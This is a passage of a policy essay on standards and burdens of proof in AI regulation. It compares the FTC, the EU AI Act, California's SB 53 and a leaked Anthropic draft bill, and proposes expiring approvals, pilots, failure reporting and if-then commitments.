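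This resolves most of the disagreement over process rules. But the group would "incentivize" testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require it, and the group still focuses on marginal risk. Neither side says how probable a catastrophe must be before a government may block a model. That was the main dispute over SB 1047, and more disclosure will help settle it only if somebody has decided how to act on the information.

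### Proof of a risk and proof of a safeguard

People who ask for "evidence-based" policy may want proof that a model is dangerous or proof that a safeguard works. These are separate claims, and a government can require different amounts of proof for each without contradicting itself.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. It orders the developer to test for this, because an unnecessary test would do little harm. The test shows that the model can do it, and the developer offers a filter. The ministry now wants to be 99% sure that the filter works before it agrees to a release, because a faulty filter could let someone make a weapon. Both decisions use the same formula, which weighs the probability of each mistake against the loss it would cause. The required confidence differs because the losses differ, so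 it is not a double standard to act against the developer at 10% and refuse to act in its favour at 90%.

The standard of proof may depend on the decision, but it would be inconsistent to grade the evidence differently according to which side it helps. An official who dismisses a laboratory attack as too artificial to show danger cannot accept an equally artificial benchmark as proof of safety. Likewise, a campaigner who believes every preprint about a broken safeguard should not reject a preprint about a successful one just because nobody has reviewed it.

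If a government requires strong proof of danger before it bans a model and strong proof of safety before it endorses one, many models will meet neither standard. The burden of proof decides what happens to those models, because whoever bears it loses when the evidence is insufficient. Evidence about catastrophic misuse is usually thin, so who bears the burden can matter more than exactly how much proof is required.

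### Who has to prove what

American advertising law, the EU's AI Act, California's law on advanced models and a federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 divide the burden differently:

| Regime | Who must produce evidence | What happens if nobody can prove the point |
|---|---|---|
| US advertising law | The seller, before making a claim | The seller may not make the claim but can usually keep selling the product |
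| EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models | The developer, before release and afterwards | The developer risks an investigation, a fine or restrictions |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which publishes its own plan and test results | The model stays available |
| Anthropic's October 2026 draft | The developer and its evaluator report; the government must prove danger | The model stays available |

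**Advertising.** The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A seller who finds the evidence only after advertising the claim has still broken the law. If the FTC sues, it has to show that the basis was inadequate, but the seller has to produce whatever it relied on. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, and the cost of testing it. The harm and the benefit correspond roughly to L and B.

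Defenders like this approach because it adjusts to the stakes and needs no licensing office. Sellers object that a demanding standard can suppress true statements. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), about health claims for pomegranate juice, a federal appeals court agreed that the company needed a randomised trial to support its claims about disease, but held that the FTC had not justified requiring two. Critics who find the approach too lenient point out that the agency usually acts after customers have relied on a claim, as it did with Workado's detector. The law also covers only what sellers say, so it requires no evidence from a company that makes no claim about its filter.

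The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption with substantiated arguments, it must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, explains how to comply. Its signatories define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well their safeguards work, and release a model only if they find the risk acceptable. They normally also need an independent outside evaluation. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

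Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer carries the burden of proof before release. After release, the Commission can ask for further safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which is a lower standard than proof that the model is dangerous.

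Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU in 2025 to pause parts of the Act for two years. The Commission says the code gives signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork. A more serious weakness is that developers define acceptable risk themselves. The Commission can challenge a lax definition, but it has to notice the problem and have staff who can win the argument.

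After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a less demanding law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on their tests when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a developer for misleading the public or breaking its own framework, but not merely for having weak safeguards, and SB 53 includes no procedure for blocking a model.

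Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal arrangements as complying with California's rules, to avoid conflicting demands. Supporters can fairly say that SB 53 is what Casper and colleagues recommend, a process law that produces evidence at low cost. But it omits the duty not to release an unreasonably risky model, which supporters of SB 1047 had wanted. A developer can comply by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it, which may discourage ambitious promises.

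### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

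The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the formula's terms, the judge would have to consider B but would have no instruction to consider L beyond finding that the danger meets the minimum.

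*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency orders against workplace and chemical hazards, and noted that the government would keep its national security powers.

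The fear of abuse has some basis. In June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the company publicly disagreed with the decision, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but still argues that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He adds that a formal procedure would be better than the improvised one used in June. Under the workplace safety law that Cimino cited, a judge can already issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

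The formula suggests that longer blocks should require more proof. A government should block a model if the probability of danger exceeds B ÷ (L + B), where B is now the loss from blocking a safe model. Suppose that unless the model goes offline, there may be an attack within days that would do $1 billion of damage, and that each day offline costs the public $10 million. A five-day block is worthwhile if the probability of the attack is above about 5%. For a 90-day block, the probability would have to be above about 47%. A judge could therefore grant a few days on modest evidence and require much more for an extension. That would also limit abuse, since a government with a weak case could not keep a model offline for long.

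Cimino also said that the draft took its risk thresholds from California law, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. California uses those thresholds mainly to define the catastrophic risks that a developer's safety framework has to address, whereas the draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model. An attack expected to kill 40 people and do $900 million of damage would fall below both limits. Leaving such an attack out of a company's safety plan would be regrettable, but forbidding the government to prevent it would be much worse.

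The department bears the burden of proof, but the developer knows the most about the model, and the department may know little beyond what the evaluator reports. The developer would choose and pay that evaluator, though the fee could not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

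Anthropic had earlier proposed stricter terms. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in its June 2026 framework Anthropic called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system to rate and assign them so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. Anthropic also wrote in the framework that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law (Anthropic, 2026). Cimino says the draft still leaves state liability in place.

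Critics mostly compare Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. The bill would require outside audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Its sponsors say it targets only the largest companies and would spare them from having to follow differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's draft, it would set standards for evaluators. Hashim considers the bill much stronger overall but thinks Anthropic's draft deals better with company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

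Both bills would override some state laws on advanced AI. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Only new legislation from Congress could make the rules stricter as the evidence changed. Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, listed what legislation should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the whole field.

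### Decisions short of yes or no

If the evidence does not meet a government's own standard for either full approval or refusal, the government can make a limited decision that also produces more evidence.

When an approval expires, the developer has to show again that the safeguard works. A shorter approval does not by itself justify a lower standard of proof. If losses build up evenly, cutting an approval from a year to three months divides both L and B by four and leaves the threshold unchanged. A shorter approval helps when policymakers have better information the next time they decide, so the approval should specify what the developer has to find out before it expires.

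The expiry also has to be automatic. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, based on a surrogate endpoint, and required a further trial. In 2019 that trial showed no benefit. The manufacturer contested the agency's proposal to withdraw approval, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. If the approval had lapsed when the trial failed, the manufacturer would have had to argue its case with the drug already off the market.

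**Pilots.** A pilot is worth running if it could change the decision and costs less than it is likely to save. Suppose a benefits agency is considering a detector of AI-forged payslips. Relying on a bad one would cost $40 million and rejecting a good one $10 million, so the threshold for relying on it is an 80% chance that it works. The agency puts that chance at 70%. Relying on the detector now has an expected loss of $12 million, and rejecting it $7 million.

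A good detector would pass the proposed pilot 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. A pass would raise the agency's confidence that the detector is good to 91%, which is enough to go ahead, and a failure would lower it well below the threshold. Following the pilot's result has an expected loss of $3.1 million (0.3 × 20% × $40 million for relying on a bad detector, plus 0.7 × 10% × $10 million for rejecting a good one). This is $3.9 million less than the expected loss from rejecting the detector now, so the pilot is worth running if it costs less than $3.9 million, including the delay.

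Pilots are less useful for filters against catastrophic misuse, because three months without an incident provides almost no evidence about attacks that might happen once in decades. A limited release can still show how many legitimate requests the filter blocks, and paid attackers can try to get past it. The White House has taken a step in this direction by ordering a voluntary framework. According to Semafor, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners.

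**Mandatory reports of failures.** Regulators need to hear about failures that only the company can see, but reporting them can hurt the company. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down dangers, because opposing lawyers may find the documents. They want governments to require documentation and let courts use it, so that companies have a reason to behave well. Under American aviation policy, which is gentler, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty.

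Compulsory records should work for planned safety tests, since a regulator can see that a document is missing. It is much harder to prove that a company failed to report a failure it never looked for, which gives companies an incentive not to look. A limited protection for prompt reports of unexpected failures would reduce that incentive, as long as it did not cover known faults that the company left unrepaired. Regulators must also expect a company that monitors its filter carefully to report more failures than one that doesn't, and punishing the higher number will discourage monitoring.

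**Responses agreed in advance.** Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that matches future findings to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that several AI companies had already promised to develop. For example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on the rule, and if no such model appears, the rule requires little beyond testing.

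There are three main views about who should write and enforce these rules. Companies can write them voluntarily, governments can require companies to write and follow their own, or governments can write the rules themselves. Transformer preferred the middle option because companies under competitive pressure tend to break voluntary promises, and nobody yet knew enough to set the details in law. It also warned that a law may come too late if legislators wait until a model crosses a danger threshold and then need two years to pass it.

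An if-then rule shifts the argument from what to do to whether the "if" condition has been met, a question METR raised about Anthropic's early warning threshold. The rule therefore has to specify who decides, what test they use, and what happens if the test is inconclusive.

The consumer protection agency from the earlier example could combine all four devices. It had moderate certainty that the scam filter blocks few legitimate requests, and very low certainty that it reduces fraud. It might let chatbot operators count the filter towards their legal duties for one year, run a pilot on a random half of accounts, and require the vendor to report every confirmed method of evasion within 72 hours. If two independent teams each get more than half of their scam requests past the filter, the filter could stop counting after 30 days unless the vendor repairs it and both teams fail to repeat the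 result. The agency and the vendor may disagree about the one-half threshold, but they should settle it before either of them sees the results.
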